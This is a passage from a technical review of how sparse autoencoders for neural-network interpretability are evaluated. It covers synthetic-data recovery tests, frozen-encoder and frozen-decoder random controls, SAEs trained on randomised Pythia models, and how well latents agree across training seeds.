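| Cosine similarity between decoder directions and true directions | The dictionary |
| Share of active latents whose feature is present | The encoder, if the directions are good |
| Replace the encoder with a slow solver that searches for the best sparse latent values, and keep the SAE's dictionary | The dictionary, if the results stay bad |
| Give the same solver the true directions | The problem itself, which may be unsolvable |

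Given the true directions, the solver recovered the features almost perfectly at every size tested. Given the SAEs' dictionaries, it did about as badly as their own encoders, with correlations of roughly 0.15–0.4 between latent values and true strengths. The paper concludes that the dictionary is the main problem.

TopK was an exception in the tests with only 100 features, where its encoder was weaker than its decoder. Its decoder directions had a cosine similarity of 0.93 with the true ones, and the solver reached a correlation of about 0.87 using them, but only 49% of the latents its encoder activated were correct.

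The paper also counted correct firings in data with 5,000 features, 10 of them present per sample.

| SAE type | Active latents per sample | Share that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | About 120 | 0.9% |
| JumpReLU | About 300 | 0.5% |
| TopK | About 10 | 3% |

Random guessing would be correct 0.2% of the time. The TopK SAE had exactly the right L0, but about 97% of its firings were wrong. L0 only counts how many latents are active, so a correct value cannot rule out this failure.

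These large-scale results may partly reflect a lack of data. The scaling experiments used only 5,000 training samples, so in data with 5,000 features, each feature occurred about 10 times on average. Real SAEs train on hundreds of millions of tokens or more. Barin-Pacela and colleagues also tested up to 100,000 samples, and the SAEs still did not catch up, but that test had only 100 features.

A standard encoder would be imperfect even with a perfect dictionary. Each latent's value depends on a single dot product with the activation, and Vafaii and colleagues prove that one such number is generally not enough when feature directions overlap. Their analogy is wet grass, which could be due to rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler therefore less likely, although the grass is as wet as before. Similarly, the evidence for one feature depends on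 which others are present, and an encoder that computes all its latents at once cannot fully account for this.

An SAE can have zero reconstruction loss and still get the strengths of features wrong. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three features, which have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) and strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The second and third partly cancel, so the activation is (0.5, 0.2). An SAE with exactly the right directions gives latent values of 0.5, 0.2 and 0. These values reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the strongest feature has a lower value than the weakest, and the third is missing.

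Further training would not fix this. Cui and colleagues prove that when features are arranged in such opposing pairs or regular polygons, an SAE with the true directions already minimises the reconstruction error. They prove full recovery only in the limit of extreme sparsity, where almost no sample contains more than one feature.

### When a sparse dictionary is unique

In Cui and colleagues' example, no method could have recovered the true strengths, because features with strengths of 0.5, 0.2 and 0 would produce the same activation. Barin-Pacela and colleagues summarise classical results on sparse coding that give conditions under which such ambiguity cannot occur.

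Suppose first that the directions are known and at most $k$ features are present. Two different explanations of the same activation would each use at most $k$ directions, so their difference would be a combination of at most $2k$ directions that adds up to zero. If every set of $2k$ directions is linearly independent, no such combination exists and the explanation is unique. In the example, the second and third directions add up to zero, so the condition fails even for $k = 1$.

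With random directions, the condition for practical recovery is approximately a minimum number of dimensions. Theory puts that number in proportion to $k \ln(m/k)$ for $m$ features, and in Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments the solver with the true directions needed about

$$d \ge 2k \ln(m/k)$$

Applied to the three artificial datasets above, the rule gives the following estimates.

| Data | Features | Present per sample | Dimensions needed | Dimensions available |
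|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 20 | About 200 | 100 |
| Plascencia, without parent features | 256 | 8 | About 55 | 64 |
| *SynthSAEBench* | 16,384 | 34 | About 420 | 768 |

The factor of 2 comes from small experiments in which all features were about equally common, so these figures are rough. Still, Korznikov and colleagues' equal-frequency data seem too crowded for anyone to identify the features present in a single sample. If the encoder of their successful TopK SAE pointed along the true features, only about a third of its firings would be correct, because interference would push many absent features into the top 20. The SAE can still recover 99.9% of the directions because errors in individual samples can average out over training.

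Learning unknown directions is harder. A theorem by Hillar and Sommer (2015) guarantees a unique dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its entries, if the data are sparse enough and contain enough different combinations of features. But the guarantee applies to the best possible solution, which can be computationally intractable to find. It also assumes a nearly exact reconstruction, so it is of little use for an SAE that leaves 30% of the variance unexplained.

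### Does artificial data assume what is in doubt?

All these tests build activations from sparse sums of fixed directions. Shi and colleagues point out that SAEs also assume that features are linear, one-dimensional, confined to a single layer and sparse enough to identify. If real features are curves, or spread over several layers, an SAE could do well on artificial data and still misdescribe a real network. *SynthSAEBench* acknowledges this, and adds that nobody knows how many features a language model has or how strongly they are correlated, so its settings are partly guesswork.

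The benchmark's designers reply that their test is easier than real data. An SAE that fails on data made to fit its assumptions is very unlikely to succeed on data that may violate them. Nonlinear features also can't explain the failure, because every feature in the test data is linear.

This reply works only if the artificial task is no harder than the real one. Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, but they are referring to correlations between features. Their 100-dimensional space is also far more crowded than *SynthSAEBench*, and real networks may be less crowded still. They treat TopK's success in the equal-frequency test as an artifact of the simple set-up, because TopK had no such advantage in their comparisons on real activations. A ranking of SAE types from one artificial dataset may therefore not hold for a language model.

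*SynthSAEBench* has better support on this point because it reproduces several patterns that researchers had already seen in language models. For example, Matryoshka SAEs do well on probing despite poor reconstruction, and raising L0 improves recall but lowers precision.

Testing an indicator on artificial data requires less resemblance to real activations than ranking SAE types does. If an SAE can explain 67% of the variance in artificial data while recovering almost none of the features, then that level of explained variance does not guarantee recovery, even if real activations look quite different. But an indicator that tracks recovery on artificial data might stop doing so when features are curved or when most of the variance lies in one direction.

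The most practical use of these tests is to check new training code or a new type of SAE before applying it to a real network. One *SynthSAEBench* run takes 15 to 20 minutes on an H100 GPU. If a method does much worse on it than the published SAEs, the method probably has a bug or a flaw that might never show up on the dashboard of a real run.

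## Comparing a run with random controls

Researchers have no true features to check an SAE against when it is trained on real activations. They can instead train a second SAE that cannot learn part of what the first should have learned, and compare the two scores. This second run is a random control.

The logic follows from Bayes' rule. Let $L$ mean that an SAE learned real features, and let $s$ be its score on some metric:

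$$\frac{P(L \mid s)}{P(\text{not } L \mid s)} = \frac{P(s \mid L)}{P(s \mid \text{not } L)} \times \frac{P(L)}{P(\text{not } L)}$$

The control shows how often an SAE gets the score $s$ without learning. If good SAEs and controls get that score equally often, the first ratio on the right is 1 and the score is no evidence of learning. If 90% of good SAEs and 30% of controls get it, the score triples the odds that the SAE has learned, which is useful but far from proof.

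There are two main kinds of control. One randomises part of the SAE to test whether the SAE's training mattered, and the other randomises the network under study to test whether the network's training mattered.

### Freezing part of the SAE

Every SAE starts out random. Gao and colleagues, for example, draw each decoder direction uniformly at random. Korznikov and colleagues make controls by keeping part of the SAE at or near this starting point while the rest trains as usual:

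- **Frozen decoder.** The decoder directions never change. The encoder can still learn when to use each of these random vectors.
- **Frozen encoder.** The encoder directions never change, so each latent responds to a random projection of the activation. Only the firing thresholds and the decoder can learn.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The decoder directions can move, but only to a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting points. After each training step, the code moves any direction that has gone further back to this limit.

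Random directions can be drawn uniformly or from a normal distribution whose covariance matches that of real activations, as estimated from 100,000 tokens. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, matching the covariance raised the explained variance of a BatchTopK SAE with a frozen decoder from 0.43 to 0.57. A covariance-matched decoder therefore already contains information from the data about which directions vary most. With a frozen encoder, the same change lowered explained variance from 0.48 to 0.11. The main comparisons use the better option for each control, so the frozen decoder gets matched directions and the other two controls get uniform ones.

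The experiments cover layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The SAEs have 32 latents per activation dimension, which gives 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. Each run used 500 million tokens, and the controls had the same data order and hyperparameters as the fully trained SAEs.

### How close the frozen SAEs came

Besides explained variance, the comparison uses three measures of how useful the latents are.

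The interpretability score again measures how well a language model's description of a latent predicts when the latent fires. Here a second model uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the latent, half of which do. The score is the second model's accuracy, so guessing gives 0.5.

The probing score is the accuracy of a sparse probe that uses either the single best latent or the best five. Chance accuracy is again 0.5.

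The editing score comes from the RAVEL benchmark. In a text about Paris, for example, the test replaces some of the latent values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo", using a trained mask to select which latents to replace. The network's output should now place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language its people speak. The score averages how well the intended change succeeds and how well everything else is preserved.

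These results are for BatchTopK SAEs at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with an L0 of 160. The dead rates are the paper's general figures for each kind of SAE, and a dash means its text gives no number.

| SAE | Explained variance | Interpretability | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | Editing | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.90 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 | 0.1% |
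| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.88 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 | – |
| Frozen decoder, matched | 0.570 | – | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 | 0.5% |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | – | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 | – |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | About 30% of latents above 0.7 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 | 1% |

The number of dead latents would not have identified any of these as controls. A run with 1% dead latents and an L0 on target looks healthy on a dashboard, even if every latent responds to a random projection.

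Randomly reassigning a trained SAE's decoder directions among its latents gives a control that needs no further training. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) uses this as one of its controls on artificial data. The encoder is unchanged, so L0, the dead count and the activation frequency histogram stay exactly the same, even though nearly every latent now adds the wrong vector. The damage can show up only in statistics that involve the decoder.

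### What the gaps say about each metric

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their controls match fully trained SAEs on all the standard metrics, and that good scores on these metrics therefore do not prove that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The second conclusion is sound, but the first overstates how closely the controls match trained SAEs.

Fully trained SAEs had significantly higher explained variance than frozen variants in all 30 comparisons, which covered five frozen variants, two types of SAE and three layers, with three seeds each. The gaps look larger when expressed as unexplained variance, which was 14.8% for the trained BatchTopK SAE, 21.5% with a soft-frozen decoder and 43% with a frozen one.

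High explained variance is therefore only weak evidence of learning. It rules out a frozen decoder, but an SAE can still reconstruct well with the wrong directions in other ways, as with the artificial data in the previous section. A high value alone also proves little, because the soft-frozen controls explained about as much variance as a fully trained SAE of the older ReLU type. A fair comparison needs a control of the same type, width and L0.

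On the other metrics, a different control came closest to the trained SAE each time. The paper's summary compares the trained SAE's probing score of 0.72 with the frozen decoder's 0.69, and its editing score of 0.72 with the soft-frozen decoder's 0.73. But the frozen decoder did much worse at editing, and the soft-frozen decoder did much worse at probing, especially with five latents, so no single control matched the trained SAE on everything. Taking the best of several noisy controls also tends to make the gap look smaller than it is.

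The right control also depends on which half of the SAE a metric reflects. Probing and interpretability scores depend on when latents fire, which the encoder determines. The encoder can still learn when the decoder is frozen, so good scores on these metrics are unsurprising. Freezing the encoder is the more relevant control because it makes the firing random, and the interpretability score did distinguish this control from the trained SAE. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7, while the trained SAE averaged 0.90.

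Probing was less discriminating even with a frozen encoder, partly because the probe can search a huge dictionary. In 2,304 dimensions, the best of 73,728 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.09 with any given direction. Suppose a topic shifts activations by 10 standard deviations along one direction, with equal noise in all directions. A classifier using that direction would make almost no errors. The best random latent would shift by only 0.9 standard deviations, which still gives an accuracy of $\Phi(0.45)$, or 67%. Dictionary size alone can therefore produce a single-latent accuracy in the high 60s.

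Fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on single-latent probing and 20 of 30 on editing. If there were no real difference, a test at the 5% level would be expected to find one or two significant results in 30 by chance. Three seeds are enough to detect only large gaps, so the remaining comparisons do not show that the SAEs were equal. For the trained SAE and the matched frozen decoder in the table, a 95% interval for the difference in probing accuracy runs from about −0.02 to 0.08.

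Comparing the three layers, again with BatchTopK SAEs at an L0 of 160, shows another problem with the editing scores.

| Layer | Metric | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder, matched | Frozen encoder, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | Explained variance | 0.852 | 0.785 | 0.570 | 0.475 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 12 | Editing | 0.720 | 0.728 | 0.554 | 0.641 |
| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | Explained variance | 0.887 | 0.812 | 0.555 | 0.562 |
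| Gemma-2-2B, 19 | Editing | 0.512 | 0.509 | 0.493 | 0.492 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | Explained variance | 0.805 | 0.699 | 0.426 | 0.424 |
| Llama-3-8B, 16 | Editing | 0.533 | 0.519 | 0.491 | 0.492 |

An edit that changes nothing fails completely at the intended change but preserves everything else, so it should score about 0.5. One JumpReLU control on Llama had zero explained variance and chance-level probing accuracy, yet it still scored 0.485 for editing. At the lower two layers in the table, even the fully trained SAEs scored barely above 0.5. The small gaps there show that the test did not work for any SAE at those layers, so they are little evidence about whether random directions are as good as learned ones. Layer 12 of Gemma is the only layer where scores were high enough to reveal a difference, and the frozen decoder scored far below the trained SAEs there.

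### Decoders that stay near their starting points

The soft-frozen control came from an observation during ordinary training. In a JumpReLU SAE with an L0 of 160, explained variance reached 0.80 after 5% of the training steps, when most decoder directions had barely moved, and ended at 0.86. At 10% of training, explained variance was 0.82. The similarities between decoder directions and their starting points at 10% were near 0.8 according to the paper's text, but near 1 according to its histogram caption.

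Korznikov and colleagues suspect that SAEs undergo lazy training, in which a large network reduces its loss through many tiny weight changes without learning new internal representations. An SAE would then keep its nearly random dictionary and mainly learn which random vectors to combine. A soft-frozen decoder tests this by preventing the dictionary vectors from moving far, and its good scores seem to support the hypothesis.

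The paper backs this up with a probability bound. For a decoder direction to line up exactly with a feature, the feature must lie within cosine 0.8 of that direction's random starting point. In $n$ dimensions, with $m$ latents and a limit of $\tau$, the probability that at least one starting point is close enough is at most

$$m \exp\left(-\frac{n\tau^2}{2}\right)$$

For $n$ = 2,304, $m$ = 73,728 and $\tau$ = 0.8, this is less than $10^{-315}$. The paper concludes that the soft-frozen SAE must perform well by combining nearly fixed random directions.

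This does not follow, because the bound covers only exact alignment. A direction can lean a long way towards a feature without reaching it. Let $r$ be the random starting direction and $f$ a feature direction, both of length 1. In 2,304 dimensions the two are almost certainly close to perpendicular. The decoder direction

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

then has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its start, so the constraint allows it. Its similarity with the feature is 0.6. Without training, even the best of all 73,728 directions would reach only about 0.09.

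Several latents can also share a feature. If ten of them lean towards it in this way, their random parts point in unrelated directions and partly cancel, so the sum of the ten has a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the feature. A "soft-frozen" decoder therefore has substantial room to learn, and its success doesn't prove that learning was unnecessary.

The paper's tests with tighter limits support this reading. The next table lists them with the fully frozen run that started from uniform directions. All runs use BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, and the second column follows from the geometry above.

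| Lowest allowed similarity with start | Highest similarity with a perpendicular feature | Explained variance | Probing, 1 latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| No limit | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |

Korznikov and colleagues compare cosine limits on decoder movement from 0.95 to 0.80 and note that probing and editing scores hardly change. However, the editing score rises from 0.562 with a fully frozen decoder to 0.681 with the 0.95 limit. That small amount of movement also provides about 60% of the total gain in explained variance. A decoder that has moved only to cosine 0.95 performs very differently from a random one, so small movement doesn't mean that the decoder has learned nothing.

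The early plateau is also weaker evidence than it appears. A histogram of movement gives every latent equal weight, but a small group of frequently active latents can account for most of the variance. If a few thousand of these had moved far, the histogram would hardly show it. The soft-frozen JumpReLU SAE ended its full training at 0.789, slightly below the value the unconstrained SAE had reached after 5% of training. Either some important directions had already moved past the limit by the 5% point, or the repeated corrections interfered with training.

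Anyone can log this movement. It requires a saved copy of the initial decoder, which takes about 680 MB for the Gemma SAEs in 32-bit precision. The most useful summary weights each latent by its activation frequency $f_i$:

$$M(t) = \frac{\sum_i f_i \cos\big(d_i(0),\, d_i(t)\big)}{\sum_i f_i}$$

There is no known healthy value for $M$. If $M$ is still falling after the loss has flattened, the dictionary is still changing and it may be too early to stop. If the unweighted average stays close to 1 while $M$ is much lower, the latents that have not moved are the rare ones.

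### SAEs trained on random networks

Freezing parts of an SAE does not test whether its latents describe anything the network learned. For that, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained ordinary SAEs on networks with random weights. They used Pythia, a family of language models, at five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each model:

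| Version | What is random |
|---|---|
| Trained | Nothing |
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Every weight matrix, redrawn from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the trained one |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, but the trained vectors for input and output tokens stay |
| Step 0 | All weights, as they were before the model's own training |
| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but each token's input vector is fresh noise, so a word never has the same vector twice |

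The TopK SAEs had 64 latents per activation dimension, an L0 of 32 and 100 million training tokens. For each of 100 latents per SAE, a language model wrote a description, then judged whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activate the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect judgement and 0.5 for guessing.

In many settings, SAEs trained on trained and random networks had similar interpretability scores and reconstructed activations about equally well. The noise control's interpretability scores were near 0.5. The curves for trained and random versions of Pythia-6.9B overlapped at the layers tested. Results were similar with SAEs trained on a billion tokens, for the two model sizes tested, and with different SAE widths or L0 values on Pythia-160M.

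The interpretability score also did not reflect large differences between SAEs. On Pythia-1B, an SAE with only 2 latents per dimension and an L0 of 4 had clearly lower explained variance and loss recovered than the standard SAE, but similar interpretability scores.

Loss recovered cannot be used for this comparison. A random network predicts text so badly that deleting a layer hardly makes it worse, so the score's denominator is close to zero.

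In the smallest models, random versions had lower interpretability scores than trained ones, and the gap narrowed as the models grew. This agrees with *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), in which interpretability scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random version. Many latents from the random model responded to a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and the researchers could not find sensible interpretations for the rest.

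The clearest difference was in how many different tokens a latent responds to. Heap and colleagues measure this as an entropy. If $p_t$ is the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, over its top passages, then

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

A latent that fires only on "papers" has an entropy of zero. Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, as expected if later layers represent more abstract properties, but tended to stay low in random networks. For each of nine example latents from random versions of Pythia-6.9B, the top passages all shared one token, such as "small", "tasks" or "Stark". Latents with both high entropy and a high interpretability score appeared only in trained networks.

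### Why random networks score well

One reply to these results is that the scoring is too lenient. Single-token latents are the easiest to describe, because "fires on the word *papers*" is a complete and testable description. A network that represents more abstract properties can score lower. Among the example latents from trained Pythia-6.9B, the four from layers 0 and 4 score between 0.84 and 0.99, and the four from layers 24 and 28 score between 0.63 and 0.80. The average score can therefore be the same for a dictionary of single-token latents and one with more abstract latents.

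Balanced tests, in which half the passages activate the latent, add to the leniency because a description can be far too broad and still score very well. Suppose a judge classifies 95% of activating passages and 95% of non-activating passages correctly. Its accuracy on a balanced test is 0.95. But if the latent is active in 1% of ordinary passages, 16% of the ordinary passages the judge picks will activate it, because false alarms from the other 99% outnumber the hits.

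*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues) tested four such scoring methods on two models and found that choices in the scoring pipeline affect the results too much for reliable comparisons between papers. This is a good reason to score a run and its control with the same prompts, judge and passages.

The other reply is that random networks really do contain sparse structure, so an SAE is right to find it. Suppose the input to a layer is a sparse combination of directions, $x = Dz$ plus a little noise, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and most entries of $z$ are zero. A layer that multiplies this by a random matrix $W$ returns

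$$Wx = (WD)\,z + \text{noise}$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the strengths $z$ unchanged, so they are just as sparse. Language also provides sparse input, since every occurrence of "papers" starts from the same vector. The residual stream carries this vector to later layers, even if every layer is random. The noise control removes this consistency, and its scores fall to chance.

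Random layers may also create sparsity. Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through a small random network with one ReLU layer and trained SAEs on the data from before and after the network. The inputs were either sparse combinations of 512 features in 256 dimensions or plain Gaussian noise. Before the network, SAEs needed much less activation to reconstruct the sparse data than the noise. Afterward, the difference was slight, because the network had given the noise some structure that a sparse dictionary could use. The paper leaves open whether sparsity inherited from the inputs or sparsity created by the random layers matters more in random language models.

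Both replies weaken the case against SAEs, and Heap and colleagues say that SAEs on trained networks may capture much that random networks lack. But the average interpretability score still isn't evidence of what training added. If a latent for "papers" exists in a random network, finding one in a trained network doesn't show that training produced it.

The comparison also depends on the data. According to earlier work that the paper reviews, SAEs found considerably more meaningful structure in trained chess-playing networks than in random ones. A useful chess concept, such as a fork, is not tied to one input token, so a random network would not simply carry it over from its input.

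### A minimal control protocol

The right control depends on the claim.

| Claim | Control | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| This metric requires a trained SAE | Untrained SAE with the same width and L0 | Evaluation only |
| The decoder matches the encoder | Shuffled decoder | Evaluation only |
| Latents fire on meaningful inputs | Frozen encoder | One training run |
| Decoder directions are meaningful | Frozen decoder | One training run |
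| The network learned these features | SAE on a re-randomised network | One training run on new activations |

1. **Start with the controls that need no training.** They can disqualify a metric within minutes. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, scored trained and untrained SAEs on image models. A measure of how well the latents preserve which images are similar was higher for the untrained SAE, perhaps because random projections preserve distances fairly well. A score for how consistently each latent responds to similar images hardly changed. Two tests did separate the SAEs. One matched latents to attributes that people had labelled, and the other checked whether the matched latents responded when a single attribute of an image changed.

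2. **Train one frozen encoder and one frozen decoder.** Use the L0 and layer of the run under test, with the same data and settings. Uniform directions for the encoder and covariance-matched ones for the decoder make the controls harder to beat. In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments a run took about 12 hours on an A100 GPU, so the two controls add about 24 hours. Three seeds for the main run and both controls would take about 108 hours in total. A soft-frozen decoder is a worthwhile third control, but it should count as a partly trained SAE.

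3. **Check that the control is a fair opponent.** Its measured L0 should match that of the main run, and its explained variance should be well above zero. Beating a collapsed control, like the one on Llama, proves nothing.

4. **Add a random network if the claim is about what the network learned.** Redraw the weights with the variances of the trained ones, because a network's original starting weights can produce activations of a very different size. Keep the trained embeddings for the stricter test. Then compare latents with similar token entropy, or leave out single-token latents. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, an analysis of 3.5 million latents, found that they are concentrated in layer 0, so a late layer gives a clearer contrast. For Heap and colleagues, one version of a model took about an hour for Pythia-70M, 10 hours for Pythia-1B and 70 hours for Pythia-6.9B,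 with SAEs at several layers.

5. **Choose the control for each metric in advance, and report the gap.** Give both scores, the difference and the spread over seeds. The gap should also exceed the noise of the evaluation itself, which Chanin puts at about 0.035 for single-latent probing. If dictionaries of different widths are in the comparison, each needs its own control. Klotz and colleagues found that an untrained SAE matches human labels better as it gets wider, simply because it has more latents to choose from, so they subtract its score at every width. On bird photographs, the corrected score for BatchTopK was highest at 512 latents, although the widest dictionary had 4,096.

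A raw gap is hard to compare across metrics with different floors. It helps to add the share of the trained SAE's gain that the control also achieves:

$$\text{share matched} = \frac{s_{\text{control}} - s_{\text{floor}}}{s_{\text{trained}} - s_{\text{floor}}}$$

For the matched frozen decoder at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the share is 67% for explained variance, with a floor of 0. It is 87% for single-latent probing and about 25% for editing, both with a floor of 0.5. On these numbers, the editing score is fairly good evidence that the decoder learned something, but the probing score is almost no evidence of it.

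## Repeating the run and adding benchmark tests

Even when an SAE outperforms every random control, many of its latents may depend on the random weights it started training from. To check, researchers retrain the SAE with a new random seed and the same data and settings, then see which latents reappear. Benchmark tests take less compute because they don't need a second training run, but many are too noisy to show which of two similar SAEs is better.

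### Matching the latents of two runs

Latents have no natural order, so latent 5 in one run may correspond to latent 20,000 in another. The usual way to pair them is by the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. Suppose runs A and B have two latents each, with these similarities:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

If each A latent is matched to its nearest neighbour, both match B1 and the average similarity is 0.85. This average hides that B2 has no close counterpart. One-to-one assignment gives each latent only one partner and uses the pairing with the highest total similarity. A1–B1 with A2–B2 adds up to 1.0, and A1–B2 with A2–B1 adds up to 1.4, so it uses the second pairing, which has an average of 0.7. The Hungarian algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all.

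In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) run the assignment twice, once on the encoder directions and once on the decoder directions. They call a latent shared if both assignments give it the same partner with a similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold is demanding because the nearest of 32,768 random directions in 768 dimensions has a similarity of only about 0.15 to a given latent.

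In real SAEs, nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one assignment give almost the same share of matched latents. Nearest-neighbour matching is therefore a reasonable shortcut for very wide dictionaries, where one-to-one assignment is slow.

### How many latents come back

Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, using the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Wider dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap, and longer training raised it.

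Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight runs. Many of these unmatched latents were interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its firings well (a score of 0.865), but its assigned partner in the other run had a similarity of only 0.10. A single run therefore lacks some interpretable latents that another run would contain.

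*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* measures how often each latent reappears in other training runs. Its main experiment used 96 TopK SAEs trained on GPT-2, and further runs compared types of SAE, all with 16,384 latents. A latent counts as stable if at least 95% of the other runs contain a decoder direction whose similarity to its own is 0.7 or more, and as unstable if at most 5% do.

| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
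|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 81% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.8% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 52% | 9.7% |

The L1 SAE was the most stable but explained the least variance. More training lowered the unstable share, but in the main TopK setting it levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

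### The case for making consistency a standard

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers should report agreement between runs alongside reconstruction and sparsity. If latents change with the seed, other groups cannot replicate findings about them, and researchers must interpret the latents of each new SAE from scratch. Steering and unlearning also assume that their target latents are well defined.

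Their measure is the mean correlation coefficient from the tests on artificial data, with a second run in place of the true features:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |\cos(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)})|$$

$\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings of the $n$ latents. TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents on Pythia-160M scored 0.80, which Song and colleagues take as proof that high consistency is achievable. But they chose each SAE type's settings to maximise this score, so 0.80 is closer to a best case than to what an ordinary run would get.

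An average similarity of 0.80 also can't be compared directly with a share of 42%. Every pair could have a similarity of 0.8, or three quarters of the pairs could be identical and the rest have a similarity of 0.2. The breakdown by frequency is more informative. The 127 rarest latents, which fired fewer than 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51, while the 33 most frequent had 0.96. Pairs with high similarity also had similar meanings. A language model rated the descriptions of the closest pairs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity, and those of the most distant pairs 1.7.

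Song and colleagues found TopK SAEs more consistent than L1 SAEs, while the other two studies found the opposite. Dead latents may explain part of the disagreement. A latent that never fires stays near its random starting direction, so it matches nothing in the other run and lowers the average agreement. Song and colleagues' L1 SAEs had many latents that rarely or never fired. Computing agreement separately for each range of firing frequencies avoids this problem.

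### What agreement proves

A new seed changes where training starts but not the loss function, so both runs can make the same error if it lowers the loss. In the earlier absorption example, two seeds could produce exactly the same direction for the "dog" latent, even though its similarity with the true "dog" feature is only 0.71.

On Song and colleagues' artificial data, SAEs matched each other less closely than they matched the true feature directions. With 160 latents for 80 features, they scored 0.77 against each other and 0.95 against the true directions. With 80 latents for 800 features, the scores were 0.60 and 0.75. The paper therefore treats agreement between SAEs as a practical lower bound on recovery of the true features. But no feature in these data implied another, so absorption like that in the "dog" example could not occur, and the bound may not hold for data where it can.

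Agreement between runs helps distinguish a trained network from a random one, which interpretability scores can fail to do. When *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* repeated its training on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents dropped sharply, but the latents' descriptions could still score highly. High agreement is therefore reasonable evidence that the latents reflect something the network learned, even if they represent it inaccurately.

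Runs can also agree because they started alike. Archetypal SAEs, a variant that builds each decoder direction as a weighted average of typical activations, had a reputation for stability. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, point out that all the runs behind this result began with the same decoder, so their distance was zero before training. Once each seed had its own starting decoder, the distance between archetypal runs fell from 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens. Ordinary TopK runs reached 0.17. (The distance is one minus the average nearest-neighbour similarity.)

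Uncentred activations can inflate agreement too. In the Pythia-160M layer of that study, the cluster centres used as starting directions had an average pairwise similarity of 0.36, which fell to almost zero after centring. A fair repeat therefore needs centred activations and a new random decoder. Logging the distance throughout training shows whether the runs converge.

### What disagreement can mean

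Low agreement between runs doesn't have to mean that either run failed. In the test with 160 latents for 80 features, several latents could represent the same feature about equally well, and the runs didn't always learn the same ones.

Features that share a few dimensions are another cause. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* trained SAEs on 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Latents for the other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but latents for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. As with dense latents, runs can recover the same subspace but different directions within it.

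The unstable latents on GPT-2 fit this account. They occupied fewer effective dimensions than the stable ones and spanned nearly the same subspace in every run. According to the paper, this does not explain every unstable latent. Each unstable latent also mattered less to the reconstruction, since removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, to allow for their firing less often, did much less damage.

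Too little training data is a more ordinary explanation. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small samples with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, the share of latents that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion was:

| Training tokens | Shared with the reference |
|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% |
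| 25 million | 17% |
| 50 million | 29% |

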